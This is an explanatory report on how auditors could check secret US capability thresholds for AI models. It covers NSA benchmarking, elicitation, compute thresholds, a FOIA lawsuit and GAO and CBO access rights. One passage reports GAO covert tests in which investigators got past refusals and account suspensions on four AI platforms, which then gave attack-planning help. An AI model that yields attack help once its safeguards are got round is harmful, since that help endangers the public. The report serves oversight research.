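# Auditing AI systems against capability thresholds that governments keep secret

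## What a secret capability threshold is, and what an auditor would need to know

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as breaking into a simulated company network without human help, at which an AI model becomes subject to a rule or a review. A government tests the model, compares the result with a cutoff, and asks more of developers whose models score above it. It can keep the test, the cutoff or both secret. The United States does this under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates "covered frontier models" through a classified benchmarking process. Budget offices, audit agencies and private auditors normally check what a rule costs and whether officials apply it properly, but they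 may not be able to see the cutoff when they check a rule like this one.

Suppose a developer lets the government test a new model that is nearly ready for release. A few weeks later, an official writes that the model is covered and asks for up to 30 days of access before the developer's outside partners get it. The developer thinks this is a mistake, because a rival released a model last month that seems just as good at hacking and received no such request. A legislative committee asks an outside auditor whether the official was right. The auditor has the official's letter and the results of the developer's own tests. To answer the committee, the auditor also has to retrace how the government's concern about cyberattacks led to a decision about this model.

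### Five steps from a threat to a designation

The path begins with a threat description: a statement of the harm that officials fear, who might cause it and what a model would contribute. It could be as specific as "a small criminal group uses a model to take over the control system of a water utility". Testers cannot try that on a real utility, so they write test tasks that stand in for it, say forty practice networks with deliberate weaknesses. They run the model on the tasks and get a score. If the model breaks into 23 of the forty, its score is 23. Somebody has also chosen a cutoff, say 20, and because 23 is above 20 an official issues the designation. (The numbers are invented.)

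The model is covered when s(m, T, e) ≥ c, where s is the score, m the model, T the set of tasks, c the cutoff and e the elicitation, meaning the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's full ability. Elicitation includes the tools they give the model, the prompts they write, the number of attempts they allow and whether they switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. Elicitation alone can determine whether a model is covered. A model with a one-in-five chance of success on each of the forty tasks would solve about 8 with a single attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, its chance on each task rises to 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent, and it would solve about 36. The cutoff is 20, so the same model is covered under the second test but not the first.

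Developers can also get better results from a model by raising what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls "test-time compute", the computing power used to run it. Safeguards also affect what a test measures. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested four widely used AI platforms. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the tests set off refusals, account suspensions or other safeguards on all four. Once investigators had got round these, each platform gave usable information for an attack, in under 12 hours of testing. A tester who stopped at the refusals would have recorded a much lower ability. Testers are also often short of time. Theo Bearman, one of the researchers quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*,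 notes that outside evaluators have already had trouble reaching firm conclusions in the time they had.

A government can publish or withhold each of the five items separately. For decades, American export-control rules contained public cutoffs, such as bit lengths for encryption or performance figures for computing hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods secret, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). GAO published what investigators obtained in its covert tests but withheld their prompts and methods, and left the platforms' names out of the detailed findings. In the EU, the designation must by law be public. *Article 52* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires the Commission to publish a current list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", with an allowance for trade secrets. A government can also stop publishing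 an item that was public. The Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's model-testing body to stop publishing capability reports (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

Information kept secret from one party may also be shared with another. Under the American order, officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, presumes that participating companies will learn their own models' scores but the public will not, and adds that even a model's developers may not learn them without a security clearance. The developer in the example might therefore know its score and its designation without seeing the tasks or the cutoff.

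The reasons for secrecy apply to some items more than others. The main reason, which Hickok gives, is that a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. That is a reason to hide the tasks, as is the risk that public tasks could end up in a model's training data, so that a high score might reflect memory more than skill. The reason to hide the cutoff is that a developer who knew it could aim to score just below it. But disclosing one item can reveal another. If the public knew that a model with a score of 18 fell below the cutoff and a model with a score of 23 did not, it would know that the cutoff was in the range 19 to 23. Officials who want to hide the cutoff therefore have some reason to hide the scores as well.

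### Compute thresholds, the published alternative

Most thresholds in AI law measure something other than ability. A compute threshold, for example, selects models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU AI Act has a threshold of 10^25. De Mooy also gives 10^26 for California's vetoed bill SB 1047, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the bill's trigger as a training cost of $100 million. Capability thresholds have a longer history in developers' own policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which a certain level of capability triggers stronger security and deployment controls.

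Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can calculate it before training. A common approximation puts training operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens comes to 6 × 10^25, above the European threshold and below the American one. The EU's legislators relied on this predictability. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that developers allocate computing resources up front and so can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold. They then have two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue with evidence that their model exceptionally poses no systemic risk.

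A developer can't tell whether a model crosses a capability threshold until there is something to test. If the tasks and the cutoff are secret, it also has to ask the government. The law firm Latham & Watkins tells its clients in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that, because the process is classified, developers of models with significant cyber-related capabilities should expect to have to engage with the government. De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before a training run finishes, whether a review will follow, but if the threshold is wholly secret, the developer can only guess.

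Compute thresholds fail mainly because the number of training operations only loosely predicts what a model can do. ESM3, a model for designing proteins, took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the EU's threshold, yet *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could still designate it on other criteria in the Act. De Mooy points out that developers can arrange their training to stay under a threshold, that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and that later steps that take little compute, such as fine-tuning, change a model without pushing it over the threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds none with an obligation tied to the computing power used to run a model after training. It concludes that compute is still useful as a first screen.

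A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated as training runs grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that pace, it grows tenfold, which is the gap between the European and American thresholds, in about 20 months. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, by April 2026, tens of models were on course to pass the EU's threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update. Publishing a threshold also doesn't make compliance easy to check, because developers report their own compute, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that none of the three jurisdictions it examines has an independent technical way to verify the figures.

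Capability thresholds fail in other ways. Weak elicitation produces a score that is too low. The tasks may also miss the danger. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) raises the objection that evaluations cannot catch failure modes nobody has thought of, and favours compute as the trigger, with evaluations used to recalibrate it over time. A test of hacking skill reveals little about biological weapons, so Bearman wants the American designation to take other domains into account. Voluntary testing also misses models that developers never submit, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

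One law can use both kinds of threshold. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but benchmarks and other technical tools can establish that a model below that threshold has them too. In recital 111, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces, the legislators wrote that the Commission should adjust the number over time and supplement it with measures of capability.

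### Cost, adequacy and application

The committee in the example wants to know whether officials tested one model properly and put it on the right side of the threshold (the application question). Another committee might ask what the rule costs government, developers and users (the cost question), or whether the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones (the adequacy question). An auditor needs different items to answer each question.

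| Item | Cost question | Adequacy question | Application question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat description | Not needed | Needed, to see what the tasks leave out | Not needed; the auditor takes the test as given |
| Test tasks | Only in outline: how much labour and computing they take | Needed | Needed, with the record of elicitation |
| Score | Useful for forecasts | Needed for many models | Needed for the model in dispute |
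| Cutoff | Useful for forecasts | Needed | Needed |
| Designation | Needed: how many, when, and for how long | Follows from scores and cutoff, unless officials overrode them | Needed, as the decision under review |

The cost question requires the least information. An auditor could roughly estimate past costs from the number of covered models, the length of each review and an estimate of what a delayed release costs. Future costs are harder to estimate, because the number of covered models next year depends on how many will score above the cutoff.

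For the application question, the auditor has to compare 23 with 20, which is trivial, and also find out how many attempts the testers allowed, which tools the model had, whether its safeguards were off and whether any of the practice networks broke down during the run. Because the developer also complained about a rival, the auditor would need the same record for the rival's model, or an explanation of why nobody tested it. Mingyan Liu, writing in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), sees a particular weakness in the American arrangement because the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside party with the right expertise can catch errors.

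Even with all five items, an auditor could not tell whether the threshold is adequate, because an official can correctly apply a badly chosen threshold. Most risks vary continuously while thresholds draw sharp boundaries, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, so any cutoff will let some dangerous models through and catch some harmless ones. To judge a cutoff of 20, the auditor needs evidence from outside the test about how much harm models scoring 15, 20 or 25 make possible. The auditor also needs to know how much harm the government is prepared to accept, and *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major regulatory framework has yet defined acceptable risk in measurable terms. That holds for public rules as well as secret ones.

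### The auditors, and what a clearance gets them

A budget office, such as the US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates the cost of legislation for a legislature, so it deals mostly with the cost question. An audit agency, such as GAO, examines how government programmes run, so its ordinary work is closest to the application question. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes GAO's covert tests of AI platforms as something of a departure from its usual reviews. GAO acknowledged that it had run too few trials for statistical significance. An inspector general audits a department or agency from within, and so starts with more access to its secrets than an outside body has.

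Private evaluators are companies and non-profit groups that test models, often by agreement with the developer. This gives them access to the model, and perhaps to the developer's own results, but not to the government's files. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a voluntary accord under which six American companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and the same limit applies to those auditors. A foreign institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models for its own government with its own tasks. It could give a second opinion on how well the model in the example hacks, but not on where the American cutoff lies. What each of these bodies can legally demand varies a good deal.

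Three separate conditions govern any auditor's access to a classified test. Classification is an official decision that disclosing certain information would harm national security, and it makes unauthorised disclosure a crime or at least grounds for dismissal. A clearance is a finding, after a background check, that the government can trust a person with information up to a certain level of sensitivity. Need-to-know is a further decision that the person needs particular information for their official work. Even the highest clearance gives no general right to read secret files, so the officials who hold the NSA's test tasks could refuse access to someone who has it. "Cleared auditor" here means one whose staff have both the clearance and permission to see the particular secret.

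Protections for developers, as well as classification, may limit an auditor's work. The American order provides for confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual-property protections for developers that give the government access to a covered model. Even if the NSA let an auditor see the tasks and the cutoff, the auditor might need the rival developer's consent before comparing the two models' records.

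## What the documents show about the classified American threshold

Almost everything the US government has published about its capability threshold is in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which takes up less than a page of the Federal Register. President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026 and gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to build the test and settle the threshold (section 3(a)), and to design a voluntary framework through which developers could submit their models (section 3(b)). The White House says it finished the framework on time but has not published it. Most other information comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters and from a lawsuit, which has so far produced a list of documents and very little of their text.

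### What section 3 makes secret

The order uses the word "classified" once, when it requires the departments to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models "and determine the threshold" at which a model should count as a covered frontier model. This clearly makes the benchmarking process secret, but whether it also makes the threshold secret depends on how one reads the "and". If determining the threshold is one of the purposes of the process, the threshold would come out of a classified process, and officials would probably treat it as classified too. If determining the threshold is a second task for the departments, nothing in the order makes it secret, although the NSA could still classify it separately.

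Most published accounts treat both the process and the threshold as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* and The Next Web describe them this way, and the Federation of American Scientists writes of a "classified threshold". Latham & Watkins, by contrast, told its clients only that the process is classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) says the process "may be classified", which is weaker than the order's wording. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that has sued for the framework, took both positions on the same day. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that the order classifies only the benchmarking methodology, but its *Complaint* (2026) refers to "classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds".

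The safest reading is that the order classifies the process and leaves open whether the cutoff is classified too. This matters to an auditor because only people with a clearance and a need to know can see a classified cutoff, while the NSA could give an unclassified one to a congressional committee at any time. The number alone would not help much in judging whether the cutoff is adequate, since a cutoff of 20 means little to someone who has never seen the forty tasks. But a developer that knew its own score could use the number to check its designation.

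The order's provision for sharing assessments "as appropriate" may not cover the threshold. The words "such assessments" more naturally refer to assessments of a model's capabilities, although Axios takes the provision to include the threshold. The order does not specify who decides what is appropriate. It doesn't name Congress, GAO or inspectors general as recipients or require reports to them, so any access they have must come from other laws.

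### Who builds the test and who decides

The three departments in charge are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency). They must consult several others, including the Commerce Department and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House. The order does not name the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that was already testing frontier models.

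After the passage on the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the Director of the NSA, who must first consult other officials. Read strictly, this means the Director would set the threshold, and the order would leave open who compares a particular model with it. The Federation of American Scientists reads the passage more broadly, as also covering the decision on each model, and Mingyan Liu's objection to the arrangement is strongest on that reading. The arrangement in practice may differ from both readings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), citing sources who had attended or heard about White House briefings, reports that various administration officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review. An auditor checking a model's designation would first have to find out who made it.

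### Thirty days, and no licence

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early. The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer planned to release a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government's access could begin on 1 September, two months before the public release. The order sets no length for the partner stage, which anyone estimating the cost of delay would need to know.

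Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Agencies keep the powers they have under other laws, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models. Because participation is voluntary, a cost estimate would have to predict how many developers take part, as well as how many of their models score above the cutoff.

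Two of the order's general provisions also affect audits. One makes implementation "subject to the availability of appropriations", and the order gives no figure for the cost of testing. The other states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer who thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model can't sue under the order itself. Section 3 contains no appeal procedure either. In many regulatory programmes, disputes between agencies and companies create a public record of how officials apply a rule, but that source of evidence is largely missing here.

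### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI used to publish its findings on what models could do and how they compared. These reports would have been the obvious official source to compare with an NSA designation. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would hand over new models for security tests before deploying them. Six days later the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

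The more important change came in June, when administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the new order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* attributes this to people familiar with the matter. The same people said that White House officials had ordered the removal of the May announcement, and that some in the administration saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. In the remarks the article quotes, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and described a government working closely together, but did not address the instruction to stop publishing.

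Later reporting confirms the halt, though not the motive. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) stated in the AP's own voice that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. By then the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It had no permanent leader, and its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

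The June instruction was tied to implementing the order. The framework was ready by August, but publication had still not resumed three months later. CAISI was still evaluating models internally in June. If it has continued, the government has a second set of results that a cleared auditor could compare with the NSA's, though the public cannot see either set.

### A framework for participants only

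On 3 August, a White House official told Axios that the framework had been complete by the deadline. The official would not describe its contents, saying the administration was not going to "broadcast" things just because they were unclassified. That remark became important in the lawsuit because it suggests that the White House did not consider the framework classified in August.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft of the framework, and on 4 August officials had gone through it with industry staff. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) cites sources who said that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and smaller companies attended. Two days later, one of Fortune's sources described only a handful of companies in the room. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources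 in reporting that only companies in the process will get the details.

People briefed at these meetings gave Axios the only definition of a covered frontier model that has reached the public. The model must have state-of-the-art capabilities, pose national security risks, and be closed-source, meaning that its developer does not release its parameters. Axios adds that the first two terms are not clearly defined. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, but the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* later reported that this might change.

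If the report is accurate, the designation depends on more than a score. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard, so a model could qualify in August while an equally capable one failed to qualify the following spring because rivals had overtaken it. "National security risks" could extend well beyond cyberattacks, the only capability that section 3(a) directs officials to test. Because open models are excluded, two models with identical scores could be treated differently. The aggrieved developer in the earlier example might find that its rival's model was treated differently because it had open parameters, not because of the NSA's test. But the sources may have been loosely describing a framework that leaves the exact cutoff to the classified process. The complaint describes the framework in a similar way, as referring to classified benchmarks and thresholds.

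According to the same sources, the framework would limit employees' access to the model during the 30 days and keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. That would help with the application question, since a test of an early version may not show what the public version can do. The access logs could also help an auditor, if the government keeps them and they include the testers' own runs.

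How many models officials examine is unclear. When Trump signed the order, the White House posted that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", as PBS reported. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director wanted much wider access but did not say which companies were taking part. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because somebody has to test a model before anyone can know that it falls below the threshold. The NSA would therefore need to see more models than it designates, and a cost estimate could involve far more tests than designations. However, wanting access does not give the agency a legal power to obtain it, and developers can refuse.

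Neither the administration nor the companies have to publish a review's results or say whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say that his company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive". He did not say in the quoted remarks whether the NSA had designated the model.

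### The freedom-of-information suit

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records that anyone requests, unless an exemption applies. On 7 August, Protect Democracy used it to request the rules from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) lists six categories of records. Three cover the framework's full text, the companies participating or invited to participate, and its legal authority. The other three cover the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the government set up under another section of the order. The group also asked for a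 Vaughn index, which describes each record an agency withholds and gives the legal ground for withholding it.

The group sent no request to the NSA, and of the three departments that had to build the test, it sent one only to the Treasury. The complaint also states that the group does not seek classified information and that the benchmarks and thresholds are "not the subject of these requests". Excluding classified material was sensible for a group that wanted a quick result, because courts seldom order agencies to release it. But the public might still not learn the cutoff even if the group wins completely.

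Protect Democracy sued in the federal district court in Washington on 1 September and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that takes effect before the court decides the case. By then, none of the four had produced a record or agreed to speed up the request. ONCD had replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The group asked the court to make the four finish their searches by 15 September and release the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of that month. It argued that the matter was urgent partly because each new model passes through the review under rules that outsiders cannot examine until it is too late to matter.

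The first records came within two weeks. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, reported on 15 September that the government had sent 132 pages, nearly all of them greyed out. He could make out little except that OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US Chief Technology Officer, Ethan Klein, were part of the conversation. His post does not name the agency that sent the pages, but they almost certainly came from OSTP, because the file he links to on Protect Democracy's website is named "1st OSTP production".

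On the same day, the two sides filed a joint report in which the group narrowed its request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on an AI news site, lists them as the framework's text, the legal authority for both programmes, the documents naming the trusted partners, and any records given to AI companies that set out the terms of GOLD EAGLE. The categories no longer included the list of developers taking part in the framework, which the group had requested in August. An auditor trying to estimate costs would probably have found that list more useful than the names of the partners.

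### Thirty records, sixty pages

On 30 October, ONCD answered for all four defendants and withheld everything. It had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and wrote that it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and says it came despite the September agreement. Bot Mutiny gives the fullest account of the index, based on the copy Protect Democracy posted.

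| Record | Pages | Date (2026) | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies (emails and one Commerce Department letter) identifying trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

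Exemption 1 covers information that the government has properly classified to protect national security. Exemption 3 applies when another statute forbids disclosure, and ONCD cites the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information. Exemption 5 covers privileged government communications, and ONCD invokes the privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

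The first record is the framework itself, which at seven pages could contain definitions and procedures, but hardly a set of test tasks. ONCD's claim that disclosure would cause "grave damage to national security" is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, unless the official was speaking loosely, somebody classified the document later, or only some of its passages are classified. In the last case, Exemption 1 would cover only those passages, and ONCD would need its other two grounds to withhold the rest. One is the 2015 Act, which shields information that companies share about cyber threats and does not obviously cover a framework written by the government. The other is deliberative privilege, which normally protects the discussion that leads up to a decision, but the White House had called this document complete and gone through it with companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation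 for American Innovation, who filed his own FOIA request for the framework, had already argued that ONCD and the implementing agencies do not have executive privilege.

ONCD cites the draft order as the record covering the legal authority for both programmes. The draft includes discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. It dates from nine days before Trump signed the final order, so it can't contain legal analysis of the final framework, which officials completed in July. Bot Mutiny could not identify anything listed in the index as terms for GOLD EAGLE.

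The 28 messages are the most informative entry. According to the index, ONCD derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government clears some of them. The order gives less detail about the selection. The earliest message is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, yet the index describes these messages as concerning a covered model. Either officials were designating models before they had finished the rules, or ONCD later applied the term to models it had handled informally. An auditor with access could settle this by comparing the date of each designation with the date the NSA set the cutoff.

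The messages averaged a little over two a week for twelve weeks. That rate gives an idea of how busy the process was, but not how many models it covered, because a single model could account for a dozen messages. The 30 records are what four agencies found under four narrowed categories, not the government's whole file. The search did not cover any test plans, scores or designation memos at the NSA.

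Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions when it published its account on 6 November. Protect Democracy can still ask the judge to reject them.

### What is public, reported and unknown

The table sets the official record, including the Vaughn index and statements by named executives, beside what unnamed sources have told reporters.

| Item | On the record | Reported by unnamed sources | Unknown |
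|---|---|---|---|
| Threat description | The order's references to advanced cyber capabilities, criminal hacking and critical infrastructure | A broader test of "national security risks" | Which attackers and harms the tasks stand in for |
| Test tasks and elicitation | A classified process, built by three departments | Advice to submit models close to release | The tasks, tools, number of attempts and treatment of safeguards |
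| Scores | Officials may share assessments "as appropriate" | Nothing | The scores, and whether developers receive their own |
| Cutoff | The NSA Director determines the threshold | "State-of-the-art" and closed-source models only | The number, whether it is formally classified and how often it changes |
| Designations | Messages from 25 June onwards about a covered model; Altman's statement that OpenAI submitted Astra | Nothing on individual designations | How many models, which ones, when and by whose decision |
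| Framework | Title, date and length | Handling rules and the exclusion of open models | The text |
| Participants | A few companies' own statements | Who attended the briefing on 4 August | Which developers have agreed to take part |
| Trusted partners | 28 messages that identify them; their origin in customer lists | Nothing | Their names, and the criteria for clearing them |
| Government spending on the tests | No figure in the order | Nothing | Staff, computing and contractor costs |

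## What the law lets budget offices and audit agencies see

Officials presumably keep the scores, the cutoff and the record of each test in files that the public can't read. Several bodies outside the NSA have a legal right to ask for these files, but an auditor who asks may still end up with nothing to publish. There may be no legal right to see the files, the agency may resist a right that does exist, or the auditor may see the files but be barred from describing them. A new statute can create a missing right, but it won't do much about an agency that already ignores the law. Neither a new right of access nor a cooperative agency helps an auditor who is barred from describing the files.

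### GAO's right to records

The law gives GAO's powers to its head, the Comptroller General. Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, every agency must give GAO the information it requires about the agency's duties, activities and finances, and GAO may inspect records to get it. The duty to give information has an exception for certain confidential spending, but none for classified records as such. The next section requires GAO to evaluate government programmes on its own initiative, when either chamber of Congress orders it, or when a committee with jurisdiction asks. Another provision makes GAO the general auditor of agencies' financial transactions, which would include spending on the tests.

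If the NSA withheld a record for an unreasonable time, GAO could send a written demand stating its authority and its reason. The agency's head would have 20 days to respond, describing the record and explaining the refusal. GAO could then report the matter to the President, the Attorney General, the White House budget director, the agency and Congress. Twenty days after that report, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington. At least 40 days would therefore pass between the demand and a lawsuit, while the government has 30 days to examine a model. GAO could establish afterwards whether officials had tested a model properly, but hardly in time to help a developer waiting to release it.

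GAO almost never sues. Its first suit against a federal official for records, in 2002, sought documents from Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force. A judge dismissed it because the Comptroller General lacked standing (the personal stake courts require). In 2017 Congress expressly authorised such suits and told courts to recognise that authorisation. This strengthens GAO's position, but judges would still decide whether the Constitution lets them hear the case.

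GAO's power over private companies is much narrower. GAO can subpoena a company's records only where a law or the company's agreement gives it access. Federal contracts often contain an audit clause, but it covers only records about that contract. Volunteering a model for testing doesn't give GAO access to the developer's internal test logs.

### When the records concern intelligence

The same statute lists three situations in which GAO can't sue:

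- The record relates to activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.
- Another statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to the Comptroller General.
- The President or the budget director personally certifies that the record falls under FOIA's exemption for privileged government communications or its exemption for law enforcement, and that disclosure could substantially impair the government's operations.

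Classification is not on the list of grounds for certification. Of the records ONCD withheld in October, the framework would be the easiest to certify, because ONCD claimed privilege for it. None of ONCD's grounds for withholding the 28 messages to AI companies would support a certification.

The foreign-intelligence exception is a greater danger to an audit because the NSA is an intelligence agency. However, the order describes the benchmarking process as an assessment of AI models' cyber capabilities, and the leading candidates are commercial products of American companies. That looks closer to defending networks, which the NSA also does, than to spying on foreign ones. According to the Congressional Research Service, a companion memorandum signed three days after the order has the NSA work with industry on AI security through its AI Security Center. The President could still designate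 the testing as foreign intelligence. The NSA could also argue that particular tasks draw on methods it uses for spying, in which case GAO might be able to sue for the scores but not for the tasks.

These exceptions block the lawsuit but leave the agency's duty to provide information in place, so GAO would keep a right that no court would enforce. Intelligence agencies have a long record of resisting that right. In 1988 the Justice Department took the view that Congress had given its intelligence committees exclusive oversight of intelligence activities, leaving no role for GAO. Kel McClanahan, a national-security lawyer, testified to House appropriators that such resistance had "greatly impeded" GAO's work, even for the intelligence committees themselves. Congress responded in 2010 with a compromise that required the Director of National Intelligence to write the access rules.

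The result was ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), or Intelligence Community Directive 114. It commits the agencies to cooperate with GAO "to the fullest extent possible", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO*. Agencies may not refuse GAO categorically, or merely because the intelligence budget pays for a programme. But they generally withhold information within the intelligence committees' purview if GAO wants it for an audit of "core" intelligence activities, which include collection operations, analytical techniques and intelligence funding. The NSA could argue that its test tasks are analytical techniques and that its spending on the tests is intelligence funding, but the argument is weak if the tests are part of its defensive work.

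GAO has been able to work on less central matters under the directive. FAS's *GAO Oversight of Intelligence Community Contractors* (2016) discusses a 2014 Senate hearing on intelligence contractors that reflected GAO's revived role. The arrangement isn't secure, though, because under the U.S. Code's *Information access by the Comptroller General of the United States*, the Director of National Intelligence must consult GAO before amending the directive but doesn't need its agreement. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal statutes, a change takes effect 60 days after Congress receives it, or sooner if the Director thinks national security requires it.

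### An order that doesn't mention GAO

GAO has a role even though Executive Order 14409 names none for it, an omission the order's critics complain about. GAO's right to records comes from statute, which an executive order cannot repeal. The President also does not direct GAO. When the Department of Government Efficiency tried to assign a team to it in May 2025, GAO declined on the ground that a legislative agency is not subject to executive orders (NPR, *DOGE tried assigning a team to the Government Accountability Office. They refused*, 2025).

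A committee could therefore ask GAO to evaluate the benchmarking process without waiting for anyone to amend the order. GAO could begin at the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which share responsibility for the test and aren't mainly intelligence bodies. GAO would have a strong claim to the framework's text, the list of participants and staff time records. Both agencies would probably consult the NSA before handing over test tasks or a cutoff that the NSA had classified.

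The critics have a better point when they say the order could have told the NSA to cooperate with GAO or to send it each designation, which would have left less room to argue over the intelligence exceptions. Without such an instruction, GAO depends on agencies' willingness and on support from Congress, and neither is assured. In 2025, after GAO found that the administration had unlawfully withheld money, the Senate's second-ranking Republican said GAO "has no authority", according to Talking Points Memo's *Republican Attacks On GAO Escalate After Office Condemns DOGE Cuts*. Russell Vought, then the White House budget director, accused GAO of partisanship. The budget director is one of the two people who can sign a certification against GAO.

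GAO must also keep any record it obtains as confidential as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks as the agency's staff. Under the statute, these rules do not authorise withholding information from Congress. GAO could give a committee a classified report on the disputed designation and then ask the NSA which parts it may publish. The developer that started the dispute might see only a paragraph saying that GAO had looked into it.

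### CBO can ask but not compel

The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires executive agencies to give the director of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) any available material the director considers necessary, except material whose disclosure would violate the law. An agency can lawfully show a classified record to a cleared analyst who needs it, so classification alone does not exempt the record. But the NSA might agree that a CBO analyst needs to know how many tests are planned for next year and still refuse to reveal the capability threshold.

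If an agency refuses to give CBO information, CBO cannot issue a subpoena or sue. Its director can complain to the committee that wants the estimate, and the committee can press the agency or use its own subpoena. Otherwise CBO has to make the estimate with the information it already has. CBO's power to get information also covers only the government, so if it asks OpenAI what a 30-day review costs the company, OpenAI can decline to answer.

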